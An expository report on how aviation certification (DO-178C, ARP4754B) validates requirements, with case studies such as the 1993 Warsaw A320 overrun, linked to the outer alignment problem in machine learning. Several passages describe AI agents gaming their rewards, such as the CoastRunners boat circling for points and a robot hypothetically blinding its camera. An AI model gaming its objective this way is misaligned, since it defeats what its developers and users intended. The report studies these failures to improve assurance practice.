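# The correct-requirements assumption in machine-learning certification and the outer alignment problem

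## Requirements, rewards and the two places where an objective can go wrong

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, fires an airbag or sets the dose from an infusion pump. In aviation and several other industries, such software may not enter service until its maker has produced evidence that it is acceptably safe. Most of that evidence concerns whether the product meets its requirements, which are written, checkable statements of what a system or component must do. A product can meet every requirement and still do harm if a requirement is wrong or missing. The correct-requirements assumption is the belief that the requirements are correct and complete.

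Artificial intelligence researchers have run into a similar difficulty. Instead of people writing the rules that a machine-learning system follows, an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well on a numerical objective. If that objective differs from what people want, the system can become very good at the wrong thing. Getting the objective to match what people want is the outer alignment problem. Anyone judging a certification argument for a learned system faces both difficulties, because either the written requirements or the training objective may be faulty.

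### Who certifies, and on what evidence

In civil aviation, the company that designs an aircraft applies for a type certificate, and a public authority grants or refuses it. In the European Union that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose *Aircraft certification* describes four steps. The agency first sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules the aircraft must satisfy. The applicant then proposes how it will demonstrate compliance with each rule. Next, it carries out the demonstration through analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests, while the agency's experts examine the work more or less closely depending on the risk. If they are satisfied, the agency issues the certificate. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) likewise requires the applicant to show compliance with all applicable requirements and to tell the regulator how it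 did so. For one Airbus model, the A321XLR, EASA's *From idea to the sky* reports over 400 joint technical meetings, 900 hours of flight tests and more than 500 certification documents. EASA also had to write "special conditions" for that aircraft because the existing rules did not fully cover a new fuel tank built into the fuselage. Regulators' own requirements can be incomplete too, though this gap was easy to spot because the tank was visibly new.

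### Verification and validation

Suppose a couple order a wardrobe 220 cm tall. The joiner builds it, then verifies it by checking its measurements against the order, and they match. But the couple's bedroom ceiling is only 215 cm high. Measuring the wardrobe more carefully would not have revealed the problem. Someone needed to check the order against the room, which is called validation.

Engineers usually say that verification is checking whether they are building the system right, and validation is checking whether they are building the right system. This wording appears in *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), a republished text from the 1990s originally written for a NASA software facility. It describes verification as relatively objective if the documents are precise enough, but validation as "extremely subjective" because it requires judging how well a system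 serves a real need. Replying to a reader, its author blamed failed validation for most software-related accidents but gave no figures. NASA's *Product Validation* defines verification as supplying evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the specification. To validate the product, engineers put it in its intended environment, with real operators where possible, and compare what happens with what the people concerned expected. A box in the guidance covers systems that pass verification but fail validation, which may lead to redesign, negotiation with the customer or, for some projects, cancellation.

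Standards define verification and validation differently, which can mislead anyone reading a certification file. As quoted in a Siemens white paper, DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware, defines validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete. The Department of Energy's *Verification and Validation* combines that check and the check of the product in a single definition. In IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, validating software means confirming that it satisfies its safety requirements specification, so the wardrobe would count as validated. The book chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* objects that this leaves engineers without a term for software that meets its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification never covered. The DO-254 sense is the useful one for questions about objectives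 because it reserves validation for checking the requirements themselves and uses verification for checking a product against them. In machine learning, "validation data" means data that developers hold back to tune a model, and it has no bearing on whether the requirements are correct.

### How a learned system gets its behaviour

A training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm optimises. Where developers have labelled examples, such as photographs marked "traffic light" or "no traffic light", the objective is usually a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Write *f* for the model, θ for its adjustable parameters, and (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) for the *N* examples with their correct labels. Training then searches for the θ that makes the average loss small:

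(1/*N*) Σ loss(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

In reinforcement learning, the system, or agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward rather than labelled answers. Training changes the agent so that its total reward tends to rise.

Either way, the designer shapes behaviour indirectly, through a formula. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes that formula as a simplified proxy for what the designer wants. Some proxies work fairly well, such as "misclassify as few of these training images as possible" for "classify any image correctly". Others fail without anyone noticing at first. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before, so resemblance to past hires became the proxy for being a strong candidate. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and Amazon's engineers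 took several months to discover this.

The terms outer and inner alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and what the trained system ends up pursuing. The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same score on those mazes. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door. If the agent goes for the red object, inner alignment has failed, because the reward matched what the programmers intended.

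Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term "inner alignment" for models that run their own search to meet an internal objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drop that condition in *Goal Misgeneralization* and show the effect in practice. In one simulated world, an agent gained a point for each apple, lost one when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned it points. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. The reward was already correct, so rewriting it was not the remedy, and an assessor therefore needs to know which kind of failure they are dealing with.

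*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies failures by what the system knows. It uses "misalignment" only for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Harm that the system causes unknowingly is a "mistake", and Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work well for mistakes. This classification does not identify the source of a failure, since a faulty objective could produce either kind.

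### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the best-known case of a faulty reward, an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent stayed in an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

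This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. When the objective is a reward, people also call it reward hacking. No component had malfunctioned. The game added up points by its own rules, and the learning algorithm raised the total. The mistake was OpenAI's assumption, when it put the game into an internal benchmark of racing games, that the score would reflect finishing the race. Checking the scoring code against the game's rules would have found no errors.

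Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on the standard used to judge it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that it is a good sign for someone developing algorithms, since the agent has found a new way to achieve the specified objective. They also note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses. A reward that produced sensible behaviour with one algorithm can therefore produce bad behaviour with a better one. Later theorems and experiments test how general the pattern is.

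In a 2018 thread titled *AI and safety* on a system-safety mailing list, Rob Alexander of the University of York remarked that any software can have a mismatch between the specification people wanted and the one its behaviour reveals, and that machine learning only adds new ways for this to happen.

### Two gaps

Intent is what the people concerned want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Something can be lost when intent is translated into written requirements, and again when those requirements are translated into the training objective that the algorithm optimises.

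A pedestrian detector illustrates both gaps. The intent is that the car should not hit people, and one system-level requirement is that it identify pedestrians. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example of how engineers turn this into a requirement that a model can satisfy: every box the model draws round a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The first gap, between intent and requirement, appears because this wording, taken literally and alone, also permits boxes that are much too small. A second requirement is needed to rule them out. The second gap is between the requirement and the training loss. The requirement applies to every box, but the usual loss is an average over examples, so a model can reduce the loss while leaving a few boxes badly wrong, even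 if every word of the requirement is right.

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between implicit intentions and explicit specification the "semantic gap". They attribute it to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Human drivers, for example, rely on a great deal of knowledge that no one had to write down.

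*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify a function such as "recognise a pedestrian" by rules. It also points out that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes complete safety requirements for each component. Burton and colleagues doubt that learning from examples makes the first gap harmless. Engineers save work on writing the specification, but they must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, which may well be harder because the finished model is difficult to interpret.

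Research on faulty rewards mostly does not distinguish the two gaps. For its boat, OpenAI had an informal goal and a score but no requirements document, and the failure lay somewhere between the goal and the score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a partial exception. In its small test worlds, a performance function hidden from the agent measures the intended behaviour separately from the reward, and so serves roughly as a requirement. Certification routinely keeps the stages separate. DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, and learning assurance, EASA's set of objectives for machine-learned components, both call for written requirements against which someone can check the product.

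### Wrong, incomplete and gameable objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two broad ways in which a designer ends up with a bad objective. One is to reward a task and ignore everything else in the environment. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or scrape walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. The other is to write an objective with an easy solution that satisfies the formula but defeats the designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera.

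A third, simpler case is an objective that specifies the wrong thing. A robot that carries parcels and blood samples around a hospital can illustrate all three cases.

- A **wrong objective** asks for something other than what people intend. The hospital wants urgent samples to arrive first, and the robot earns a point for every item it delivers, so it does the short, easy trips and leaves the samples for later.
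- An **incomplete objective** leaves out something that matters. The robot earns points for prompt delivery, nothing in the formula mentions fire doors, and it waits for its next job in front of one.
- A **gameable objective** can be scored highly by behaviour that defeats its purpose. The robot earns a point whenever the scanner at a ward entrance reads a parcel label, and it rolls back and forth past the scanner with the same parcel.

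The categories overlap. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and whose reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The reward was gameable because it was incomplete. It did not specify which way up the block should be or where it should be placed.

Each fault can enter through either gap, and for an assessor that matters more than the label.

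| Fault | Between intent and requirements | Between requirements and training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The hospital wants urgent samples first; the requirement asks for as many deliveries per shift as possible | The requirement puts urgent samples first; the reward counts deliveries |
| Incomplete | Nobody writes a requirement to keep fire doors clear | The requirement exists; the reward has no term for it |
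| Gameable | The requirement asks for a label scan at the ward entrance, which can happen without a handover | The requirement asks for a handover to a nurse; the robot earns its reward for scans |

Verification may catch a mismatch between the requirements and the training objective. A tester who has the written requirement and watches the trained robot can see samples arriving late, a blocked fire door or a parcel that never leaves the tray. This works only if the tests include the relevant situation and the tester measures against the requirement rather than the robot's reward, which would be high in all these cases.

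When the requirements don't match the intent, the robot does what the document says and correctly passes verification. Only validation can then catch the fault. Of the three kinds of faulty requirement, the gameable one is probably the hardest for a reviewer to catch on paper. "Scan every parcel at the ward entrance" reads well because a human porter who scans a parcel goes on to hand it over. The loophole may become apparent only after an algorithm has spent a long time searching for ways to earn points. The question for each certification practice is therefore at which step, if any, it would catch an objective that is wrong, one that is incomplete, and one that a learned system can game.

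## Checking software against requirements, and checking the requirements: DO-178C and ARP4754B

Civil aviation splits verification and validation between two documents. DO-178C, the software standard completed in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, is almost entirely about verification. Engineers validate requirements at the aircraft and system level under ARP4754B, which EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International released in December 2023. The software file therefore contains plenty of evidence that the code meets its requirements, but very little that the requirements are right.

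According to Siemens, verification in DO-254, the hardware companion to DO-178C, means evaluating whether an implementation meets its requirements, while validation examines the requirements themselves. DO-178C left its own glossary entries for both words unchanged from the 1992 edition, DO-178B. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, lists the new and changed glossary terms, and neither word is among them.

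### From system requirements down to tests

A software team working to DO-178C starts from requirements written by systems engineers, who decide what the whole system must do and allocate part of that to software. They also give the team a software level, from A to E, based on the worst outcome to which a software error could contribute. Level A is for software whose misbehaviour could bring down the aircraft, and Level E, which carries no objectives, is for software with no effect on safety. DO-178C has a chapter on these system matters, but Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the chapter sets no objectives and that nearly all of it is for information only.

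The team then works down through two levels of requirements, which George Romanski, head of the avionics verification company Verocel, described in an interview with Wong (2014), *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. High-level requirements express what the software should do at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them.

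Suppose a system requirement is to warn the crew when fuel runs low. A high-level requirement might be to switch on the warning when the reading from either wing tank drops below 750 kg. A low-level requirement might be to average the last 20 readings and compare the result with 750 kg, so that sloshing fuel does not trigger false alarms. The programmer writes source code for this, and a compiler turns it into the object code that runs on the aircraft.

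At each step, engineers compare what they produced with what they started from. The presentation *DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012), by an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, maps these comparisons for DO-178B, and DO-178C kept the same structure.

| Product | What engineers compare it with | What else they check |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | System requirements allocated to software | Accuracy, consistency, verifiability, compatibility with the hardware, conformance to standards |
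| Low-level requirements | High-level requirements | The same |
| Software architecture | High-level requirements | Consistency, verifiability, separation between parts of the software |
| Source code | Low-level requirements and architecture | Accuracy, consistency, verifiability, conformance to standards |
| Object code | High-level and low-level requirements | Robustness to abnormal inputs, compatibility with the target computer |
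| Tests | Both levels of requirements, and the structure of the code | Correctness of the test procedures and results |

DO-178C requires engineers to check high-level software requirements against system requirements, but it has no objective for checking the system requirements themselves.

Higher software levels add more checks of the same kind. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written by two NASA researchers for the FAA, explains the reasoning behind the standard and what each level adds. At level D, the team must show that its high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. Level C adds checks that the high-level requirements are verifiable, follow the project's standards and contain accurate algorithms. It also adds the objectives for low-level requirements. At level B, someone independent of the author must carry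 out many of the checks. Level A extends that independence and tightens the rules on testing. These checks make the code less likely to depart from the system requirements, but they don't make the system requirements themselves more likely to be correct.

By the same principle, engineers must derive test cases from the requirements, not from the code. Some companies sell tools that generate tests from the structure of the code. Romanski called this a violation of DO-178C, because such tests risk checking what the code does instead of what it is supposed to do. But if a requirement is faulty, a test derived from it will pass when the software behaves in the faulty way the requirement specifies.

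Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers can use coverage to justify ending testing and to find missing requirements. Romanski explained that if a block of code never runs during the tests, either the requirements are incomplete or the software does something they don't call for.

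Coverage analysis catches a missing requirement only when a programmer has noticed the need and written code for it anyway. If nobody thought about a fuel sensor that sticks at its last reading, there is no requirement, code or test for it, and coverage can still reach 100 percent.

### Where DO-178C does question a requirement

Software reviewers check the high-level and low-level requirements themselves for accuracy and consistency, which can expose two requirements that contradict each other or a formula with the wrong units. It is less clear how far the accuracy check goes. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C doesn't define accuracy, so they had to assume that the people on each project had agreed on a meaning. A conscientious reviewer could use this check to object that 750 kg is too low a threshold for a fuel warning, while another could just confirm that the figure matches the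 system requirement.

The standard does even less to ensure that requirements are complete. It calls for complete documents, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires a team to show that its high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Teams that use formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, are a partial exception. Cofer notes that a team replacing unit tests and structural coverage with formal analysis must demonstrate that its set of requirements is complete. Mathematics can help show that the requirements specify an output for every input, but deciding whether each output is the one people wanted still takes judgement about intent.

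Cofer illustrates the value of formal analysis with a project at Rockwell Collins, where engineers checked the software that decides which display appears on which cockpit screen. They translated English requirements into 563 formal properties and used a program called a model checker to search the design models for violations. They found 98 errors. Independent reviewers compared each formal property with its English original, because a mistranslation would have led the model checker to prove the wrong thing. Neither the model checking nor the review tested whether the English requirements were the right ones.

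Derived requirements, which engineers add during design, are the strongest exception. The 20-reading average in the fuel example is a derived requirement. No higher requirement mentions it, and it delays the warning by several seconds, which could matter in a fast leak. DO-178C has the software team explain why each derived requirement exists and send the requirement and the explanation to the system processes, including the safety assessment. Pothon explains that this applies to derived requirements from every stage of software development. The people who receive them know more about the aircraft than the programmer does, and they may spot a hazard that can't be seen from the code alone.

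This feedback works only if the team recognises a requirement as derived. DO-178C made derived requirements harder to overlook by changing the definition so that a requirement that traces to a higher-level one can still count as derived if it specifies additional behaviour. The averaging rule traces to the low-fuel warning, so it might have passed as an ordinary refinement under a test based on tracing alone. Pothon adds that a software team needs experience and maturity to apply the concept correctly.

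The safety argument behind DO-178C depends on this exchange. As Holloway and Graydon reconstruct it, the standard supports a claim about safety almost entirely with evidence about correctness. Correct software can still be dangerous, so the argument is valid only if the requirements eventually include everything needed to make the software safe enough. A separate safety process has to ensure that they do, and Holloway and Graydon think some critics of DO-178C have missed this dependence altogether.

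Holloway and Graydon point out that if the system requirements overlook a hazardous state, or even require the system to enter one, a team that follows DO-178C may well implement those bad requirements correctly. They warn that the standard alone would serve a community badly if its software developers write their own requirements. That warning applies to a machine-learning team that invents its own reward, unless someone outside the team examines what the reward is for. Holloway and Graydon also wonder how long safety assessment and software development can remain separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more entangled with the system around it. The FAA has explored an alternative route to approval based on a small set of "overarching properties".

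### How engineers validate requirements under ARP4754B

The correct-requirements assumption is thus part of the software standard, not of aircraft certification as a whole. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) explicitly includes validating requirements among its practices. Engineers derive requirements for the aircraft's systems from those for the aircraft, and then derive requirements for individual "items", which Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes as hardware or software elements. By the time a requirement reaches a software team, systems engineers should already have checked whether it is correct, though they can get this wrong, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

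The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped working, worked incorrectly or operated when it should not. They classify each resulting failure condition by its effect. In the definitions Pothon gives, a catastrophic condition causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous condition may seriously or fatally injure a relatively small number of occupants other than the flight crew. Major and minor conditions reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, with major conditions having the larger effect. Conditions in the mildest class have no effect on safety.

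The severity of a failure condition determines how rare it must be. Severity and the system's architecture together determine the system's development assurance level (DAL). Hardware AI Review's *What Is ARP4754A?* gives the target for a catastrophic condition as a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The level has to trace to a specific failure condition, so a manager cannot just declare a system to be level B. But if nobody thinks of a failure condition, engineers write no safety requirement for it and may develop the function with too little rigour.

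Engineers then check the requirements for correctness and completeness. To check correctness, they examine each requirement for errors, ambiguity and conflict with others. Completeness is a property of the whole set, and it is harder to check because engineers can't examine a requirement that nobody has written. The contents list of the 2010 edition, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, has two headings under completeness. One is for templates and checklists, which record questions that engineers learned to ask on earlier projects. The other is for the involvement of users, operators and maintainers, who know how people will use the aircraft in practice. Both methods depend on somebody having met the problem before or being able to imagine it.

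Engineers can validate a requirement by six methods, which differ in what they can find. Tracing the low-fuel warning to a higher requirement shows why it exists, but the higher requirement may itself be wrong. In an engineering review, experienced people judge the requirement directly, but they are limited by what they know. Engineers could use analysis to calculate whether 750 kg of fuel leaves enough time to reach an airport. They could also model fuel burn under different failures, or test the warning with pilots in a simulator. Finally, they can argue from similarity, citing good service on an earlier aircraft, but this argument is sound only to the extent that the new aircraft resembles the old one and people fly it the same way.

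Some requirements depend on facts that nobody has established yet, such as how quickly a pilot will respond or how much water a runway will hold. Engineers record these as assumptions and then have to justify them. The record matters because an assumption that looks obvious to one team may be false for the people who operate the aircraft. Adopting this process late creates extra work. *A Practical Approach for Integral Process of Aircraft Systems Validation and Verification* describes projects that were already well advanced when compliance with ARP4754 became mandatory, and whose engineers had to rearrange existing certification documents.

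The rigour of validation depends on the DAL. For a level A function, the 2010 edition required traceability, an engineering review and at least one of analysis, modelling or testing. According to Balashova's *Release of ARP4754B* (2024), ARP4754B relaxes this. Traceability and review remain the primary methods, and engineers add the others where those two are not enough, for example by modelling a requirement with a complex set of states. For levels A and B, the standard also recommends that the people who validate requirements be independent of those who write them.

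The change avoids pointless modelling of simple requirements, but it relies more on someone's judgement that a review was enough. For example, the hospital robot's instruction to scan every parcel at the ward entrance would trace to a sensible purpose and would probably pass a review.

ARP4754B also puts more emphasis on unintended behaviour. Balashova explains that development plans should cover how engineers will find and reduce it, and recommends testing during integration with out-of-range values, noise on the data bus and power interruptions. This part of the process is the most likely to reveal a gameable requirement, since testers look at behaviour that nobody asked for. But these tests mostly cover faults and odd conditions, and a learned system can find a loophole even when every sensor and cable works normally.

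On 11 June 2026, SAE International issued the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), an information report to help engineers put the standard into practice. It gives additional information on areas that may need clarifying, and it supplements ARP4754B but does not replace it. Its contents are recommendations, not regulatory requirements, and SAE may revise it as engineers gain experience with the standard. Use of the standard is also growing, because EASA reuses ARP4754B's validation process for learned components.

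### The A320 landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 arrived at Warsaw from Frankfurt in heavy rain, with 70 people on board. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind, on the approach, so the pilots flew it faster than normal. By the time they landed, the headwind they expected had become a tailwind. The right main wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left main wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, leaving 1,275 metres to stop. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

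For most of those nine seconds the crew were trying to brake, and the aircraft's own logic prevented it. An A320 has three means of slowing down on the runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed in flight could cause a crash, so the system first had to establish that the aircraft was on the ground. The conditions were:

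- **Ground spoilers:** selected by the crew, and either the shock absorbers on both main landing gears compressed or the wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Thrust reversers:** selected by the crew, and both shock absorbers compressed.
- **Wheel brakes:** in the primary braking mode, the wheels on both main gears turning faster than 80 percent of a reference speed that the braking computer calculates.

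Compressing each shock absorber took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes, or 12.6 tonnes for the pair. Leyman (1996) calculated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 149 knots, roughly the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings still supported 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. Only 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels, too little to compress both shock absorbers even if the aircraft had landed level. Leyman estimated the delay for a level landing at about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because the worn, lightly loaded tyres were sliding on a film of water instead of spinning up. The spoilers and reversers started to work only when the left gear was firmly down, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more.

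Neither standard in its present form applied to this aircraft, which Airbus built in 1990, two years before DO-178B and six before the first ARP4754. The case can still show what each would do with the same requirements. Written as a single decision, the spoiler rule is:

deploy = selected AND ((left strut AND right strut) OR (left wheel fast AND right wheel fast))

Code that implements this expression complies with its requirement and traces to it, and the requirement is consistent and verifiable. Under the level A coverage rule, the most demanding in DO-178C, testers must show that the left strut can change the outcome by itself. To do this, they keep the right strut compressed and the wheel-speed alternative false, and switch the left strut from compressed to uncompressed. When it is uncompressed, the correct result under the requirement is that the spoilers stay in. The aircraft produced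 this combination of signals for nine seconds at Warsaw. Engineers following the rule would have tested it in advance and recorded the absence of spoilers as a pass.

If the software team had chosen the 72-knot threshold itself, it would have had to send the figure and the reasons for it to the safety assessors as a derived requirement, which might have helped. If the threshold came from the system requirements, the team only had to implement it.

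Validation had a better chance of catching the problem. A functional hazard assessment should list two failures for the spoilers, deploying in the air and failing to deploy after landing. The logic guarded well against the first, but its protection against the second depended on the assumption that soon after touchdown either both shock absorbers would compress or both sets of wheels would spin up. Under ARP4754B, engineers would record and justify that assumption, and this step should have caught the problem. Analysis or modelling of a fast landing on one wheel, on a flooded runway, would have shown the assumption failing. In the terms used for objectives, the requirement was incomplete because it did not ensure braking in every landing where the crew would need it.

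Pilots and operators could have helped with the completeness check. Lufthansa's manual let crews add up to 20 knots to the approach speed when they expected wind shear, while Airbus's manual allowed 15. Leyman calculated that the logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal speed, so Lufthansa's rule left a margin of only 3 knots, and gusts could exceed that.

A validation team might have done this analysis and still approved the logic. Leyman calculated that with an extra 20 knots of speed, a tailwind at the permitted limit of 10 knots and a level touchdown, both shock absorbers would have compressed without delay and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. The runway was 2,800 metres long. In the actual landing at Warsaw, the aircraft crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots above its normal approach speed, and the tailwind at touchdown was well over the limit. To find the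 problem, the team would have had to consider landings outside the manuals' limits that crews might attempt anyway.

The braking logic was one of several causes. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and named the design of the braking system as a contributing factor, noting that the crew could not override it. Leyman estimated that removing the braking delay alone would have cut the stopping distance to 2,745 metres, just short of the runway's end. Leyman's lower figure of 2,510 metres also assumes normal tyre grip. Better speed control or a runway without standing water would also have prevented the accident, and Leyman saw little point in singling out one cause.

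The later A330 and A340 could start the braking sequence with one main gear and the nose gear on the ground. Leyman had also heard informally that Airbus introduced new logic to remove part of the lift as soon as an aircraft touches down. Both designs change what the software is required to do on landing, which the software at Warsaw had done as its own requirements specified.

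## How requirement errors get through validation

Warsaw was a single accident, so it can't show how often validation misses a faulty requirement. Few people have studied this directly. The closest attempt is *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, which DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) of Boeing wrote under contract to the FAA. They looked for where requirements for modern avionics go wrong and asked whether the guidance at the time, mainly the 2010 edition of ARP4754, would have prevented those errors.

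### Eight scenarios and ten experts

DeSalvo and Fogarty collected eight real scenarios. Two came from investigations of incidents in airline service, and the rest from interviews, problem reports and faults noted during testing. They also sent a questionnaire to ten Boeing specialists, each with more than 20 years in the industry. Seven people at Boeing and three elsewhere answered a later questionnaire about remedies.

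In one scenario, specialists reviewed the time allowed for the handshake between an aircraft's autopilot and its primary flight controls and agreed that it was correct, so the design went ahead. Testers discovered that the handshake took too long only when they tried an unusual case, an upward-sloping runway with one engine out. They caught the error because they tested beyond normal airline operations and looked at how the aircraft behaved, not just at whether the handshake took the specified time.

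In another case, the error affected a passenger flight. On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 36,000 feet on autopilot after leaving Perth when its nose pitched up. The aircraft rose to 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off. The crew landed safely back at Perth. Four years earlier, one of the accelerometers in the unit that measures the aircraft's motion had failed and begun to give falsely high values. The unit excluded that accelerometer, but it also restarted every time the aircraft's electrical system did, and nobody had specified everything it had to initialise on power-up. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, the unit's software, which complied with DO-178B, began using the first one again.

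In a third scenario, the designers of the MD-11's autopilot assumed that crews would disconnect it before moving the controls by hand, as the flight manual instructed. In 1996 and 1997, crews worried about their altitude or speed moved the controls with the autopilot still engaged, and the aircraft lurched. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended clearer manuals, but it also wanted new autopilots designed so that manual inputs could not cause an upset.

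DeSalvo and Fogarty grouped the problems under four root causes:

- incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements
- incorrect implementation of correct requirements
- inadequate analysis of how a change to one system affects others
- poor planning of the programme and its technical work

They thought the industry was good at making code match its specification. They rated the guidance on requirements-based testing generally acceptable but found critical gaps in the guidance on identifying missing requirements.

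According to the specialists, several problems arose where different companies or teams had to write compatible requirements, because each team attended first to its own needs. The specialists also warned against relying too heavily on reviews, which catch only a limited set of errors. That warning also applies to ARP4754B, which relies heavily on review.

The specialists also complained that a requirement can become separated from its intent, so that engineers verify only its wording. In one example, a program took two and a half minutes to calculate take-off performance. A laboratory tester had noticed the delay but did not report it, because the pass criteria set no time limit. The specialists proposed recording the reason for each requirement beside it, or writing a parent requirement that states the intent. Either would give a tester grounds to object to a result that meets the written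 criteria.

The study is limited as evidence. Most of the people consulted worked for one manufacturer, and the questionnaire listed ten types of problem for them to consider. It also asked what percentage of errors fell into each type, and the reply was that percentages were the wrong way to look at the matter. DeSalvo and Fogarty also report that Boeing's analyses of cascading failures led to design changes that the industry guidance alone would not have prompted, but they don't say how many.

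### Counting the causes

In 1993 Robyn Lutz examined software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the NASA spacecraft Voyager and Galileo. According to the summary in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that made the mistake likely.

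About half of the safety-related errors were behavioural faults, where a function was present but worked incorrectly (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo). The main human cause of behavioural faults, omitted operations and wrong limits was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause. Errors at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Errors that did not affect safety more commonly started in the design phase.

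Lutz's sample is unusual because engineers caught these errors before they could do harm. Validation had still failed, because the requirement errors among them survived until the last stages of testing. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) later argued that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems, such as spacecraft, after deployment.

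The most quoted percentage comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 percent. Changes after commissioning caused 20 percent, design and implementation 15 percent, operation and maintenance 15 percent, and installation and commissioning 6 percent. The 44 percent is only 15 incidents, so even if HSE had chosen its sample at random, the true share could plausibly be from about 29 to 61 percent. The sample probably wasn't random, because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet meant to raise awareness through cases in which obvious defects could have been prevented. Its incident analysis dates from 1995.

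The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also attributes by far the largest class of problems to mistakes in eliciting, recording and analysing requirements. It cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors accounted for only 3 percent of the failures due to software developers' mistakes. Security was a partial exception, because most reported vulnerabilities were in the code. According to the report, however, data on software failures were too incomplete and unreliable for proper scientific evaluation.

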